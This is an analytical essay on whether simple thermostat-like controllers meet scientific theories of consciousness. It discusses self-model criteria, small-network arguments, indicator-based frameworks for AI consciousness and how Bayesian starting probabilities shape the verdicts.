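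Condition 4, that the model represents the system as a cause of changes, clearly holds for changes in what the insect senses. The model has to reflect that turning right moves the flower to the left of the view, but it could leave out that landing on the flower bends the stem. The estimating controller's model does include an effect on the environment, namely that its heater warms the room. The 2025 version of the theory comes closer to including such effects, because the insect estimates the value of possible actions before it selects one.

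The theory also requires a single spatial model weighted by the animal's needs, which none of the five conditions requires. Nematode worms combine several senses in a central nervous system, but Klein and Barron exclude them because they cannot locate themselves or anything else in space. The six heating controllers fail for the same reason, since each has one thermometer and no information about where anything is. A controller can therefore meet all five conditions without being conscious on this theory.

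### Does the midbrain evidence hold up?

Some commentators on Klein and Barron's paper doubt that the midbrain is enough for consciousness even in humans. One, Sean Allen-Hermanson, cites a study of people waking from anaesthesia which found that minimal cortical activity was necessary. Klein and Barron reply that nearly all of this activity was in one region, the anterior cingulate cortex. Damage to that region on one side is not usually associated with loss of consciousness. Damage on both sides can leave patients unmoving and silent, but there is substantial evidence that they remain conscious.

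Blindsight is a bigger problem for Klein and Barron, because damage to the visual cortex seems to remove visual experience even when the midbrain is intact. They distinguish the capacity for experience, which they attribute to the midbrain, from particular experiences, to which the cortex contributes. They remain neutral on whether structures below the cortex are sufficient for any particular visual experience in humans. But a creature feels something only if it has particular experiences, so the argument for insects also requires that a brain without a cortex can produce some. Mallatt and Feinberg, who mostly support the hypothesis, suggest that the mammalian cortex may have taken over functions from older structures. If so, human brain damage is an unreliable guide to animals that never had a cortex.

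Cruse and Schilling (2016), in *No proof for subjective experience in insects*, question whether insects need an integrated model to navigate. Separate rules might produce the same routes, just as a table of starting times could reproduce the planning controller's behaviour. Recordings from the central complex are better evidence than the routes because they show what the insect's brain keeps track of.

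Other critics accept the self-model but doubt that experience comes with it. Allen-Hermanson has asked whether bees might be "natural zombies", with all the right functions and no awareness. Klein and Barron expect scientific progress to show where such arguments go wrong. In their 2025 paper, they openly assume that certain brain activity is sufficient for consciousness, then try to describe that activity. They compare themselves to the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who explained why some traits are inherited together by assuming that chromosomes were involved in heredity, long before anyone knew how. Morgan's assumption led to predictions that breeding experiments could test, but nobody has a comparable way to test whether a bee feels anything.

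The assumption causes the most trouble with machines. A room-cleaning robot may map a room, locate itself on the map and choose where to go. Klein and Barron still doubt that it has the right kind of process, because they judge a system by how it solves these problems. They say that the process in animals is still unknown. Until somebody describes it, nobody can use their theory to identify what the robot lacks.

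They also claim that an organism without the right kind of centralised modelling cannot be conscious, and the thermostat case depends on this necessity claim. The medical evidence gives it little support. The midbrain also helps to keep the rest of the brain awake, and an injury disrupts all the functions of the damaged tissue together, so a patient who loses consciousness after such an injury may have lost it for a reason unrelated to the model.

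### Experiences without a sense of self

Adults sometimes report experiences in which their sense of self weakened or disappeared. These seem better counterexamples than jellyfish, because few people doubt that the adults experienced something.

In depersonalisation, people feel detached from their own thoughts, emotions or bodies, as though watching themselves from outside. This is a weak counterexample, because a woman who complains that she feels unreal still has a point of view and knows she is talking about herself. Large doses of psychedelic drugs such as psilocybin can have a stronger effect, which researchers call ego dissolution. People may report that the boundary between themselves and their surroundings vanished, or that for a time there was nobody having the experience.

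Some experienced meditators describe a state of "pure awareness" with almost no other content. Alex Gamma and Thomas Metzinger studied such reports in *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)* (2021). In an online survey in five languages, they asked meditators to answer 92 questions about the experience by marking points on a continuous scale. Of 3,627 responses, 1,403 were usable. The participants' median age was 52, and 77% meditated regularly, most often in the Vipassana or Zen traditions. Gamma and Metzinger used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to vary together, and settled on 12 factors that explained 44% of the variation in the answers. One was "Emptiness and Non-egoic Self-awareness", and others concerned peace, luminosity, mental agency and the perception of body and space.

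The study describes in detail what meditators say, but it cannot establish that their experiences lacked a self. Factor analysis shows which answers go together, not whether they are accurate. The phrase "non-egoic self-awareness" even suggests that some kind of self-awareness remained. Many participants also practised in Buddhist traditions that teach that there is no lasting self, which may have influenced how they remembered and described the experience.

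All reports of experience without a self come from memory, and from people who have self-models when they give them. If a meditator says "I was aware, but there was no self", she is treating the episode as part of her own past. Her brain may have marked it as hers while it was happening, which would have required some kind of self-model, or only when she recalled it, in which case the experience itself may have been selfless. Her report would be the same either way. She may also be mistaking a lack of memories about herself for a memory of having had no self.

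A model can operate without appearing in experience, so a meditator may have had a self-model even if she accurately remembers experiencing no body. Suppose the self-calibrating controller has a screen that shows only the room's temperature. Nobody watching the screen would see the stored heater strength, but the controller would still use it to set the power. Similarly, if the meditator sat upright throughout, her nervous system probably had to predict the effects of its own muscle commands to keep her balanced.

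Supporters of the self-model criterion can give this reply because none of the five conditions requires the self to appear in experience. But this also means questionnaires can't test the criterion. A better test would measure the self-model itself. People usually feel their own touch less strongly than the same touch from somebody else, and the standard explanation is that the brain predicts the effects of the body's movements. Researchers could check whether this difference persists during experiences that people later describe as lacking a sense of self. If it disappeared, at least one part of the self-model would have stopped working while experience continued.

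### Which self might be necessary

The word "self" has at least two meanings in these reports. A person's narrative self is her idea of who she is, including her past, her character and her plans. Her minimal self is only a point of view and a body that acts. *A Philosophical Perspective on the Relation between Cortical Midline Structures* similarly distinguishes thinking about oneself from being a subject of experience. It connects being a subject with an organism's implicit ability to recognise the sensory signals its own actions produce.

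The evidence counts against any theory on which consciousness requires a narrative self. Infants have not yet formed one, most animals presumably never do, and ego dissolution seems to suspend it in adults while they still have experiences. But the five conditions do not require a narrative self. A bee could meet them without any idea of its own past, and the self-calibrating controller can too.

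It is much less clear that anyone has had an experience without a minimal self. Depersonalisation leaves the point of view in place. Ego dissolution and pure awareness might remove it, but the evidence that they do is people's memory of something missing. Kiverstein holds that a minimal sense of self is intrinsic to every conscious state, because whatever I perceive, I perceive from my own perspective. If he is right, the meditators have lost only their narrative selves. But his claim is about what experiences are like, so it does not show that a system must model itself as an actor to have them. Showing that would require a further argument that only such a model could give an experience its point of view.

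The evolutionary story does not show that consciousness requires a self-model. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, suggest that consciousness may have arisen because brains came to simulate an animal and its surroundings together. Even if it did, this would explain how animals became conscious, not whether anything else could become conscious in another way. All the beings we confidently regard as conscious belong to lineages of moving animals, which needed some model of their own movements whether or not experience depended on it. A thermostat does not move and has no such need, so its lack of a self-model is weak evidence that it has no experiences.

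## What to conclude when a very small device passes

The estimating controller meets all five conditions of the self-model criterion on a literal reading, and the self-calibrating controller adds only a number that it can revise. Anyone who drops the criterion because they find it absurd that either device has experiences may also have to drop many scientific theories of consciousness, because very small systems can meet the conditions of those theories too.

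### Networks of fewer than ten neurons

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, took several processes that researchers had proposed as the basis of consciousness. For each one they described a tiny network that has the process but that few people would call conscious:

| Proposed basis of consciousness | Small network that has it |
|---|---|
| Recurrence (signals return to the neurons they came from) | Two neurons connected to each other |
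| Synchronised firing | Three interconnected neurons |
| Competition in which feedback stabilises the winner | Seven neurons |
| A loop of perception and action | Two neurons, as in a thermostat |
| Complex organisation | Nine neurons |

In the thermostat, one neuron senses the temperature and signals to another, which switches the heater. The loop closes through the room. A thermostat with two temperature limits also has to remember whether its heater is on, and the second neuron can do this by exciting itself. Suppose it fires whenever

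19.5 − T + s > 0

where T is the room temperature and s is 1 if the neuron is already firing and 0 if it is not. It starts firing below 19.5 °C and stops above 20.5 °C, exactly like the on-off thermostat. Because the neuron's signal returns to it, this network has recurrence as well.

The nine-neuron network is less convincing, because it has few neurons only by making each one very complicated. It consists of three weakly linked clusters of three neurons, and each neuron has 2^p possible states, described by p bits. The neurons in a cluster agree on the first bit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, and on each later bit in half the time of the one before. Agreeing on all p bits takes 200 (1 − 2^−p) milliseconds, which stays below 200 however large p is, so a cluster can have as many states as anyone likes. But if p is 10, each neuron needs 1,024 distinguishable states, and the last vote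 takes 0.2 milliseconds, which is shorter than a nerve impulse.

Herzog and colleagues also consider criteria a theorist might add to exclude small networks. Requiring attention would not exclude them, because attention needs only one extra input from a second group of neurons, which could be very small. Requiring cognition is not enough, since a basic calculator finds the square root of 2 better than most people do. Requiring a large network is not enough either, because ten billion neurons in a row, each connected only to its neighbours, seem no more likely to be conscious than three.

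"Consciousness & the small network argument" concludes that the proposed features are often necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. The small networks are evidence only that the features are not sufficient, so necessity needs separate evidence. There is some evidence that recurrence is necessary. A stimulus often seems to reach consciousness only after several hundred milliseconds, and single neurons lose their signals much sooner, so something has to keep the signal going, and recurrent connections could do this.

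They say that similar considerations apply to higher-order theories, but they do not describe a network for them. The noise-monitoring controller comes close to being one, because it represents how unreliable its own sensor is. It would be a counterexample to a theory on which any representation of one's own sensing is enough for consciousness, but not to Rosenthal's, which requires a thought. The self-testing controller can't serve as such a network, because it does not represent its own readings.

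However, it does extend the argument to the self-model criterion, and the estimating controller does so with less machinery. Six idealised neurons could hold that controller's present reading, previous reading, heater command, estimate of the outside temperature, predicted change and prediction error. The connections would encode the heater's strength. For example, the connection from the command to the predicted change would have a weight of 0.0488 × 20 = 0.976.

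### Precise theories and vague ones

In *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) made the small network argument one of four tests and applied them to 13 theories. Another test is whether a theory can determine which systems besides awake humans are conscious. Passing one of these two tests tends to make a theory fail the other. If a theory defines its mechanism precisely, an engineer can build a tiny version, but if it describes the mechanism loosely, nobody can tell which other systems have it.

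Higher-order theories can fail in either way. If a higher-order thought is just the second stage of a two-stage computation, every two-stage computer program is conscious. If it is a thought in the everyday human sense, the theorist has to explain what would count as its equivalent in an octopus or a machine. Doerig and colleagues think attention schema theory may escape the small network argument, because a model of attention plausibly requires some complexity. But they warn that defining such a model computationally could bring the problem back. The heating controller that records which of its three sensors has control suggests that it would.

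Supporters of integrated information theory accept that two mutually connected neurons are conscious. Supporters of global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, usually deny that a workspace of a few neurons is conscious. They then need to say what a larger workspace adds, and that addition may explain more about consciousness than the broadcasting does. J. G. Taylor claimed that full consciousness requires many neurons, but Doerig and colleagues point out that millions of neurons that all do the same thing behave like a single neuron.

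### Accepting that the device is conscious

Someone who accepts that a very small device is conscious does not need to revise the criterion when the device passes it. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) considered a series that runs from fish to slugs, simple neural networks and thermostats, and found no principled place where experience should "wink out".

Besides arguing from the smallness of the steps, he looks in *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"* for something that every conscious system must have. He rejects the ability to report experiences because it would exclude cats and dogs. Complexity matters only because of what it makes possible, just as life requires complexity because adaptation and reproduction do. When he considers how people see colours, the essential feature seems to be that the system makes distinctions and uses them to control its behaviour.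 A thermostat does this with hot and cold. He imagines a creature whose injuries have left it able to feel only hot and cold, and sees no reason to deny that it has experiences.

The creature is good evidence that an experience could contain just one distinction. It is weaker evidence about thermostats, because its experience may depend on much of a brain that has no counterpart in a thermostat.

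Failing to find a dividing point is also weak evidence that there isn't one. Nothing about water at 1 °C suggests that it will freeze at 0 °C, and someone who knew nothing about molecules might find any freezing point arbitrary. Nobody understands experience well enough to know whether it begins at a comparable point.

In *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, Romain Brette argues that it is a mistake to place brains and thermostats on one scale of information-processing systems. He concludes that a thermostat can't be conscious of temperature, because only an outside observer can link its signal with temperature.

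A reader of the post, Sam N, replied that a current injected into his visual cortex would make him see a flash, even though it would carry no information about light. An experience can therefore occur when its signal has lost its usual connection with the world. This is a reply to Brette if he means that the thermostat has no experience at all, but not if he means only that it has no experience of temperature. Brette leaves open whether the thermostat and the room together might have experiences.

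Chalmers was more confident that experience is something over and above physical processes than that simple systems have it. Like Brette, he questioned whether a thermostat has experience while nothing in it changes, and he suspected that some activity is necessary. He also suggested that thermostats might have only "protophenomenal" properties, unfamiliar ingredients from which experiences are made. This would make a conscious thermostat easier to accept, but it would add properties that nobody understands.

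Even if a thermostat were conscious, that would not vindicate a theory that predicted it. Lloyd used NETtalk, a small neural network that captures distinctions among English speech sounds, as a model of consciousness. Chalmers replied that he found it harder to believe that NETtalk explains experience than that it has experience. A model of processing explains how a system makes distinctions and acts on them, but not why this feels like anything, and a bigger model would have the same limit. Likewise, the self-calibrating controller's equations explain how it finds the right power on a cold day, but if it were conscious, they would not explain why.

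### One subject or many

If small networks are conscious, then many parts of a brain presumably are too. Ten neurons that all connect with one another contain 1,013 groups of two or more. If recurrence were sufficient for consciousness, each group could count as having its own experience. Yet a person seems to have only one stream of experience at a time. The combination problem, as philosophers call it, is the difficulty of explaining how small consciousnesses could make up a large one.

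Herzog and colleagues imagine two separate networks of three neurons, each conscious. If somebody connects them, there might be one consciousness, two, or several new ones formed by different groups of neurons. The assumption that each small network is conscious doesn't determine which.

Chalmers allows that there may be many subjects in one head. Processing that a person calls unconscious might be conscious for some other subsystem, whose experiences she could no more share than another person's. This explains why she doesn't notice them, but not why her own experience comes from the particular system it does. He finds the idea of so many experiences in one brain more counterintuitive than the idea of experience in a thermostat. A rule might reduce their number, for instance by requiring that a system amplify information so that it has a large effect on what happens next. But he notes that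 much amplified information does not seem to be conscious. A thermostat also amplifies information, since a slight bend in a metal strip can turn on a powerful heater.

He also doubted that a complex experience is just the sum of simple ones. A person looking at a plain blue wall has an experience that seems smooth and unified, though the underlying activity consists of a great many separate events. This mismatch is known as the grain problem, and it affects any attempt to explain human experience as a combination of experiences as simple as a thermostat's would be.

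Under integrated information theory's explicit rule, only the most integrated of several overlapping systems is conscious. Doerig and colleagues object that a system never scores lower than its parts on this measure, so the only conscious system might be the universe, depending on how far the search for the highest score extends. Supporters have to say where the search stops, and experiments offer little help. In masking experiments, researchers can compare what happens when someone sees a picture with what happens when she doesn't see the same picture, but no such comparison exists for a two-neuron network.

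### Adding life

A theorist can avoid these consequences by adding a condition that small devices seem to fail. Wilson (2018), in *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon*, argues that consciousness belongs to animals that move and protect themselves. In her view, it evolved because some useful activities are hard to automate, such as reacting to an unexpected event, learning a new skill or mentally rehearsing an action. An unconscious machine might manage all of these, but it would need more energy and more elaborate hardware than an animal could maintain in the wild. It would therefore be astonishing to find consciousness in something that had no use for it.

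Wilson argues that it would be crazy to think a thermostat is conscious. It has nothing like a cerebral cortex or the equivalent structures in an insect's brain, it does not compete to reproduce, it makes no decisions, and "it is stuck to the wall".

An engineer could make a thermostat that moves. Wilson describes Valentino Braitenberg's "vehicles", the simplest of which is a toy whose sensors connect directly to its wheels. With a temperature sensor on each side driving the opposite wheel, the toy turns towards warmth. It moves and avoids the cold with no more machinery than some thermostats have. Wilson can say that the toy still has no decisions to make. But the battery device that switches to sleep mode when it predicts that its charge will run out makes a simple decision about its own survival, or at least about staying in operation.

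Whether only animals would be conscious depends on what kind of property consciousness is. Wings evolved because they were useful, so we don't expect rocks to have them. Weight is also useful to animals, since it keeps them on the ground, but everything with mass has weight. The example is Wilson's, and her argument requires consciousness to be more like wings than weight. She bases that comparison partly on what people lose when consciousness fails. People with blindsight can post a letter through one slot but do not know what to do when there are two. This evidence is suggestive, but the damage that removes their experience also damages the processing behind it.

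Even if consciousness evolved in animals, it might also occur elsewhere, just as fireflies evolved the ability to produce light but stars and light bulbs produce it too. Wilson accepts this and allows that engineers might one day make conscious synthetic animals by copying the features that are necessary and sufficient for consciousness in real ones. Her argument gives a reason to doubt that thermostats have such features by accident. But it doesn't identify the features, so it can't rule them out in a small device.

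### Adding a history that no copy can inherit

Learning is another possible addition, though a controller could meet Cleeremans's version of it by learning its set-point. Khadangi proposes a condition that depends on a device's physical history, so that copying its memory would not be enough. He conjectures that a process has the most basic kind of experience exactly when it meets four conditions:

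- An unbroken chain of physical causes connects its earlier and later states.
- The process itself settles which of several alternatives it takes.
- What it settles now alters the conditions under which it settles something later.
- Those consequences remain within the same physical history, which no copy can take over.

Khadangi excludes the ordinary thermostat because an equivalent unit could replace it without interrupting any accumulated history. This is hard to reconcile with his claims that short-lived internal states can satisfy the third condition and that only actual replacement breaks a history, not the possibility of it. When the on-off thermostat switches its heater on at 19.5 °C, it stores a bit that keeps the heater on at 20 °C. As long as nobody replaces the unit, that bit comes from its own earlier switching. The thermostat therefore seems to meet all four conditions as worded,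 although its history never contains more than one bit. Khadangi could require a longer history, but he refuses to add a complexity threshold just to exclude simple systems.

Khadangi openly accepts this result for simple controllers that keep learning, provided they meet the conditions robustly. Suppose the heater's strength has fallen from 20 to 16 and the self-calibrating controller has updated its settings to match. With 5 °C outside, it sets the power to 15/16, or 94%, whereas a new unit with the original settings would start at 75%. A new unit with a copy of the old one's memory would also start at 94%. On his view, this copy would not continue the original subject, but it could begin a history of its own. The condition therefore makes it impossible to transfer a subject by copying, but it doesn't make it any harder for a small device to be a subject.

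Khadangi's conjecture also gives a definite answer to the combination problem. Suppose two self-calibrating controllers heat adjoining rooms, and warmth leaks through the wall between them. If an engineer insulates the wall and each controller still meets the four conditions, they were already two candidate subjects. If neither could meet the conditions without the other, they were parts of one candidate subject. Khadangi applies the same rule to living things, so an animal might contain several minimal subjects. He considers this a risky prediction, because finding several separable processes in an animal would count against his conjecture if there were strong independent evidence that the animal had only one subject.

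Khadangi concedes that someone could imagine a "liability zombie", which meets all four conditions and feels nothing. He denies that such a thing is really possible, but calls this a conjecture that the conditions do not prove. If another condition is added, and an engineer can describe and build a device that meets it, one can still ask whether that device feels anything. Excluding the thermostat is therefore not enough reason to add a condition, which also needs support from cases where people already have good evidence of experience.

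### Limiting the theory to known cases

A theorist can also decline to apply the theory to devices, as Whyte and colleagues do by limiting theirs to humans and animals with similar brains. Scientists often restrict laws this way. For example, the force a spring exerts is proportional to how far it is stretched, but only up to a point.

An engineer can find the point where a spring stops obeying Hooke's law by stretching it. There is no corresponding test for a theory of consciousness. If a theory that worked for humans failed for a heating controller, nothing the controller did would reveal the failure.

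The restriction is also hard to define without deciding which features of the known cases matter. Doerig and colleagues discuss a patient who lives a normal life with a greatly reduced brain volume. A theory limited to "brains like ours" has to explain whether this brain is similar enough, and in what respect. Doerig and colleagues compare the problem to describing a word processor by pointing to the computer it runs on. That computer is enough to run the program, but other machines can run it too, and studying only one would not reveal what they must have in common.

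The restriction would turn the self-model criterion from a claim about all systems into a claim about animals. The criterion might still help someone judge whether a fish or a bee is conscious, but it would not settle whether a heating controller is. Accepting that limit is reasonable for a researcher who studies human vision.

### Rejecting the criterion

The remaining response is to conclude that the criterion is wrong, because the device meets it and has no experience. The logic is simple, but how secure is the second premise? Since the criterion implies that the controller is conscious, a consistent person can't be more confident in the criterion than in the controller's consciousness:

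P(the criterion is true) ≤ P(the controller is conscious)

Suppose someone had given the criterion a 30% chance of being true and the controller a 1% chance of being conscious. Once she realises that the controller meets the criterion, she has to lower the 30%, raise the 1%, or do both to be consistent. If there were strong evidence for the criterion, she should raise the 1%. At present, the main support for it is that the animals people think are conscious also seem to model themselves, so it is more reasonable to lower the 30%.

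That conclusion relies on an intuition with a mixed record. Wilson notes that the view that nonhuman animals have no experiences was still current in the mid-twentieth century. Most scientists have since abandoned it because of detailed similarities between animals and people in behaviour and in the nervous system, but nobody has found comparable similarities in thermostats.

An argument from simplicity can't replace the intuition that a thermostat isn't conscious. The argument is that engineers can explain everything a thermostat does without mentioning experience, so there is no need to suppose that it has any. But as Wilson shows, if neuroscientists could explain all her behaviour in the same way, it would not follow that she was unconscious, and she thinks the same holds for cats and dogs. Her own reason is that a thermostat's range of abilities is too far from that of any creature we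 have grounds to think conscious. This is a fair reason for a low probability, but it weakens as engineers add abilities to the device, and those same abilities bring it closer to meeting the theories' conditions for consciousness. The intuition is strongest for the on-off thermostat, but that device fails the criterion, so it can't be a counterexample to it.

Evidence from people would be better, because nobody would have to judge whether a machine is conscious. In discussing theories of bodily selfhood, Cea pointed out that the nervous system keeps regulating the body during dreamless sleep. Suppose researchers found that a woman's brain, during such sleep, was using a model of both her cold bedroom and the warmth her body could produce. She would then meet all five conditions without being conscious, and the sufficient reading would fail. A defender could reply that the part of her brain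 that controls her temperature has experiences she does not share, but he would then have to explain how her head came to contain a second subject.

### What a conscious controller would be owed

The writer Brian Tomasik thinks that consciousness comes in degrees and that people choose where to draw its boundaries. On this view, there is no hidden fact about whether a heating controller is conscious. People deciding how to treat it have to choose which of its similarities to themselves they care about, and how much.

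Doerig and colleagues mention biology as a partial precedent. Biologists have no single theory of life, but they understand processes, such as reproduction and the regulation of internal conditions, that together separate living things from nonliving things. Consciousness might turn out to be a similar collection of processes, in which case a thermostat would have a little of it.

Counting a thermostat as conscious can have surprisingly large moral consequences. If a thermostat mattered one billionth as much as a person, a billion thermostats would together matter as much as one person. But no measurement supports that or any other fraction. Many people will also reject the idea that they can choose what counts as conscious, because whether someone is in pain does not seem to depend on how others classify her.

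Even people who believe there is a fact of the matter may conclude that a conscious thermostat has no interests. An experience has valence if it feels good or bad, and perhaps only such experiences can make a subject's life go better or worse. The theorists who take simple consciousness most seriously do not claim that it has valence. Chalmers thinks that if a compact-disc player has experiences, they are probably only a "flat" structure of bits, and Khadangi says that a minimal subject need not suffer as humans do. A thermostat would have no reason to prefer one experience to another if neither felt good or bad.

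We cannot tell from anything in the on-off thermostat whether either of its states would feel bad. When it is 5 °C outside, the device is on three quarters of the time, so it would be uncomfortable for that long if being on felt unpleasant, and for the remaining quarter if being off did. Its behaviour would be the same in both cases, so someone who wanted to help it would not know whether to warm or cool the room.

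A controller that learned which conditions to avoid would be a better clue to consciousness, since avoidance often accompanies unpleasant feelings in animals. It would not be proof, because a program can assign a negative number to a cold room without feeling anything bad. If being away from its set-point did feel bad to such a controller, the remedy would be to keep the room at 20 °C with a strong enough heater, which its owner presumably wants too.

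## Combining the theories into one verdict

The planning controller seems to meet Friston's condition for consciousness as he words it, but it fails Rosenthal's, and Whyte and colleagues do not apply their theory to devices. Someone who gives each theory some chance of being right needs a way to combine these answers. Researchers who assess AI systems have the same problem, and their methods apply to a heating controller too.

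### A list of indicators

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) list 14 "indicator properties", each necessary for consciousness according to at least one theory. They claim only that a system with more of the indicators is more likely to be conscious, and they don't endorse any of the theories. They look at how a system works rather than how it behaves, because engineers can train a system to imitate human behaviour.

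The method takes as a working hypothesis computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. The probability that a system is conscious then depends on how closely its functions resemble those in a theory, how strong the evidence for the theory is, and how likely computational functionalism is. A simple way to combine these is to multiply them. Suppose someone gives functionalism a 50% chance, a particular theory a 20% chance if functionalism is true, and the planning controller a 5% chance of performing the function the theory describes. That theory then adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points, to the controller's probability of being conscious. The 5% is the hardest figure to defend, because theories rarely specify the minimal version of a function that counts.

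Butlin, Long and a partly different group of co-authors published a revised version in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025). This version also uses indicators to inform probabilities, and it allows for indicators from theories nobody has proposed yet.

Six of the 14 indicators in the 2023 list concern agency, the effects of a system's outputs on its inputs, or higher-order monitoring. The two controllers score as follows, if the planning controller keeps the self-calibrating controller's way of learning its heater's strength:

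| Indicator | On-off thermostat | Planning controller |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from feedback and selects outputs to pursue goals, especially competing goals | No | Partly |
| Models how its outputs affect its inputs, and uses the model in perception or control | No | Yes |
| Has generative, top-down or noisy perception | Doubtful | Yes, in a small way |
| Monitors its perceptions to tell reliable ones from noise | No | No |
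| Has a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, which heeds that monitoring | No | No |
| Codes its inputs sparsely and smoothly, which generates a "quality space" | No | No |

The on-off thermostat pursues a goal but never learns. Holding a temperature steady is by itself weak evidence of consciousness, because regulation can be sophisticated without awareness. Butlin and colleagues cite the brain's regulation of hormones, which people are never aware of. The planning controller learns but has only one goal. It would be a stronger candidate if it also had to save fuel.

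The planning and estimating controllers both pass the second test because they predict how their heater commands will change their sensor readings. Planning therefore doesn't improve a controller's result on this test. An engineer could meet the fourth test by adding the noise-monitoring filter. The last test is harder to meet because it requires a code that is both sparse and smooth. In a sparse code, each input activates only a few of many units, and in a smooth one, similar inputs have similar codes. A stored temperature is smooth, since 19 is close to 20, but it can't be sparse because it is a single number.

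### From indicators to a probability

The list ranks the planning controller above the thermostat but does not give a probability that either is conscious. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) calculates one. The model contains 206 indicators, which are properties that experts can more or less observe. The indicators are evidence for 20 broader features, such as agency and self-modelling, mostly through narrower subfeatures. The features are evidence for or against consciousness according to 13 "stances", which include scientific theories and looser views, such as the view that consciousness requires a resemblance to living things. The final probability is an average over the stances, weighted by how plausible a small group of experts found each one.

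Under this definition, a system models itself if it "actively creates and maintains a functional model" of its own capabilities, states and characteristics. The self-model should let the system predict its own behaviour, understand its limitations and tell itself apart from others. The planning controller partly meets this definition, because it stores its heater's strength and can work out that a weak heater will not warm the room by six o'clock. But its model contains no others to tell itself apart from. Unlike the self-model criterion, this definition does not require a model of the wider environment.

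Controllers can easily meet several of the indicators. One is "sensory control", which a system has if its inputs change in predictable ways when it acts. Even the on-off thermostat has this, because its heater warms its sensor. Another is the ability to distinguish changes the system caused from outside ones, and the estimating controller is the simplest candidate for this. A third is simulating specific future scenarios, which the planning controller does every night.

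How much a feature matters depends on the stance. The higher-order stance gives self-modelling the greatest weight on the model's scale, the attention schema stance gives it a strong weight, and the embodied agency stance does not list it. A thermostat lacks one of the features that the embodied agency stance does list, which is being an organism. With its heater, though, it might seem to fit that stance's broader description, which allows consciousness in "even simple systems" that use perceptual feedback to control a body towards a goal.

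Two settings determine a feature's weight. Support is how many times more likely the feature is in a conscious system than in an unconscious one, and demandingness reflects how rare it is in unconscious systems. On the attention schema stance, the settings for self-modelling imply a 75% chance that a conscious system models itself and an 11% chance that an unconscious one does. Every system starts with a one-in-six chance of being conscious, or odds of 1 to 5. If we knew only that a controller modelled itself, we would multiply those odds by the ratio of the two chances, about 6.7, which would raise the probability that it is conscious to 57%.

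But experts judge the indicators, not the feature itself. Suppose that a certain indicator is present in 75% of systems that model themselves and 11% of those that do not. A conscious system then has the indicator with probability

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.11 = 0.59

and an unconscious one with probability

0.11 × 0.75 + 0.89 × 0.11 = 0.18

The indicator is therefore only 3.2 times as likely to appear in a conscious system as in one that isn't, and it raises the probability of consciousness from one in six to 39% instead of 57%. Each layer of inference between an indicator and consciousness weakens the evidence. The support that indicators of self-modelling can give is also limited, because any number of them could at most make us certain that the system models itself.

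Shiller and colleagues do not report a result for a thermostat. The simplest system they tested is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that answered from fixed scripts. Its probability of being conscious was 0.006. This figure is a poor guide to the planning controller's probability, because ELIZA had no model of itself or of anything it could affect.

The model's developers acknowledge that every stance can be satisfied in fairly trivial ways, which is the problem that small networks raise. The model treats each property as either absent or present "to a sufficient degree", so survey respondents must judge for themselves whether one stored number counts as a self-model.

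### The thermostat's score of 0.000

Chandaria and colleagues scored a thermostat using a framework that sorts theories by the level of description they treat as critical for consciousness: a system's behaviour, its computations, its physical causal structure, its regulation of itself as an organism, or its involvement with its environment. The five levels have 37 indicators in total. Each level receives a probability, and evidence at one level also affects the others. The result is a weighted average of the five probabilities.

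The thermostat is credited, with "considerable charity", with two of the 37 indicators: responses that scale appropriately and homeostatic regulation "of some kind". The second is charitable because a thermostat regulates a room rather than itself. With equal weight on every level, the result rounds to 0.000, meaning it is below one in 2,000. It remains 0.000 if most of the weight goes to behaviour and computation, or to the organism and its environment.

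Chandaria and colleagues use this case to check the framework, so the figure is not independent evidence about thermostats. If the thermostat had scored 0.4, they would presumably have revised the framework rather than their view of thermostats.

ELIZA's low score doesn't add independent support either. Chandaria and colleagues took the strengths of their indicators from the closest equivalents in the Digital Consciousness Model and made them more extreme. The two models share one author and many assumptions, so they would tend to agree even if those assumptions were wrong.

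The thermostat's score also depends on treating all 35 other indicators as absent. Under the framework's rules, an indicator that cannot apply to a system should not count for or against it. Some of the behavioural indicators are conversational tests, which a device that cannot speak arguably cannot take. Leaving those tests out would probably change little for the thermostat, because it lacks so many other indicators, but it matters for borderline devices that also cannot speak.

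The result for a fly bears more directly on the self-model criterion. Chandaria and colleagues invented a plausible set of indicators for a fly with no self-model and no monitoring of its own mental states, and its probability of being conscious came out at 0.913. The fly scores well because it has every indicator at the organism level and most of those at the environment level. Since the inputs are invented, this is not evidence that flies are conscious, but it does show that a system can score highly in this framework without a self-model. Anyone who holds that a self-model is necessary for consciousness would have to give such a fly a probability of zero.

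### How far the starting probability decides the result

All these calculations need a probability to start from. Bayes' rule then updates it:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is if the device is conscious than if it is not. Suppose that the planning controller's self-model has a ratio of 3. Someone who began at 10% had odds of 1 to 9, which become 3 to 9, or 25%. Someone who began at 0.1% had odds of 1 to 999, which become 3 to 999, or 0.3%. Both accept the same evidence and update correctly. The table adds a ratio of 45, which is roughly what the Digital Consciousness Model gives to self-modelling on the higher-order stance:

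| Starting probability | After evidence with a ratio of 3 | After evidence with a ratio of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 98% |
| One in six | 38% | 90% |
| 10% | 25% | 83% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.3% |

To bring the second person from 0.1% to 25%, the evidence would need a ratio of 333.

Shiller and colleagues chose a starting probability of one in six partly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see, and they do not claim it is the right one. They trust the direction of each change and the ranking of the systems more than the final figures. For a heating controller, the starting probability needs another basis. One could use the share of similar things that are conscious, but that share depends on what counts as similar. It is presumably close to zero for heating equipment and much higher for things that plan, many of which are animals. Someone who compares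 the controller with things that plan has already used the fact that it plans, so she cannot count its planning again as evidence.

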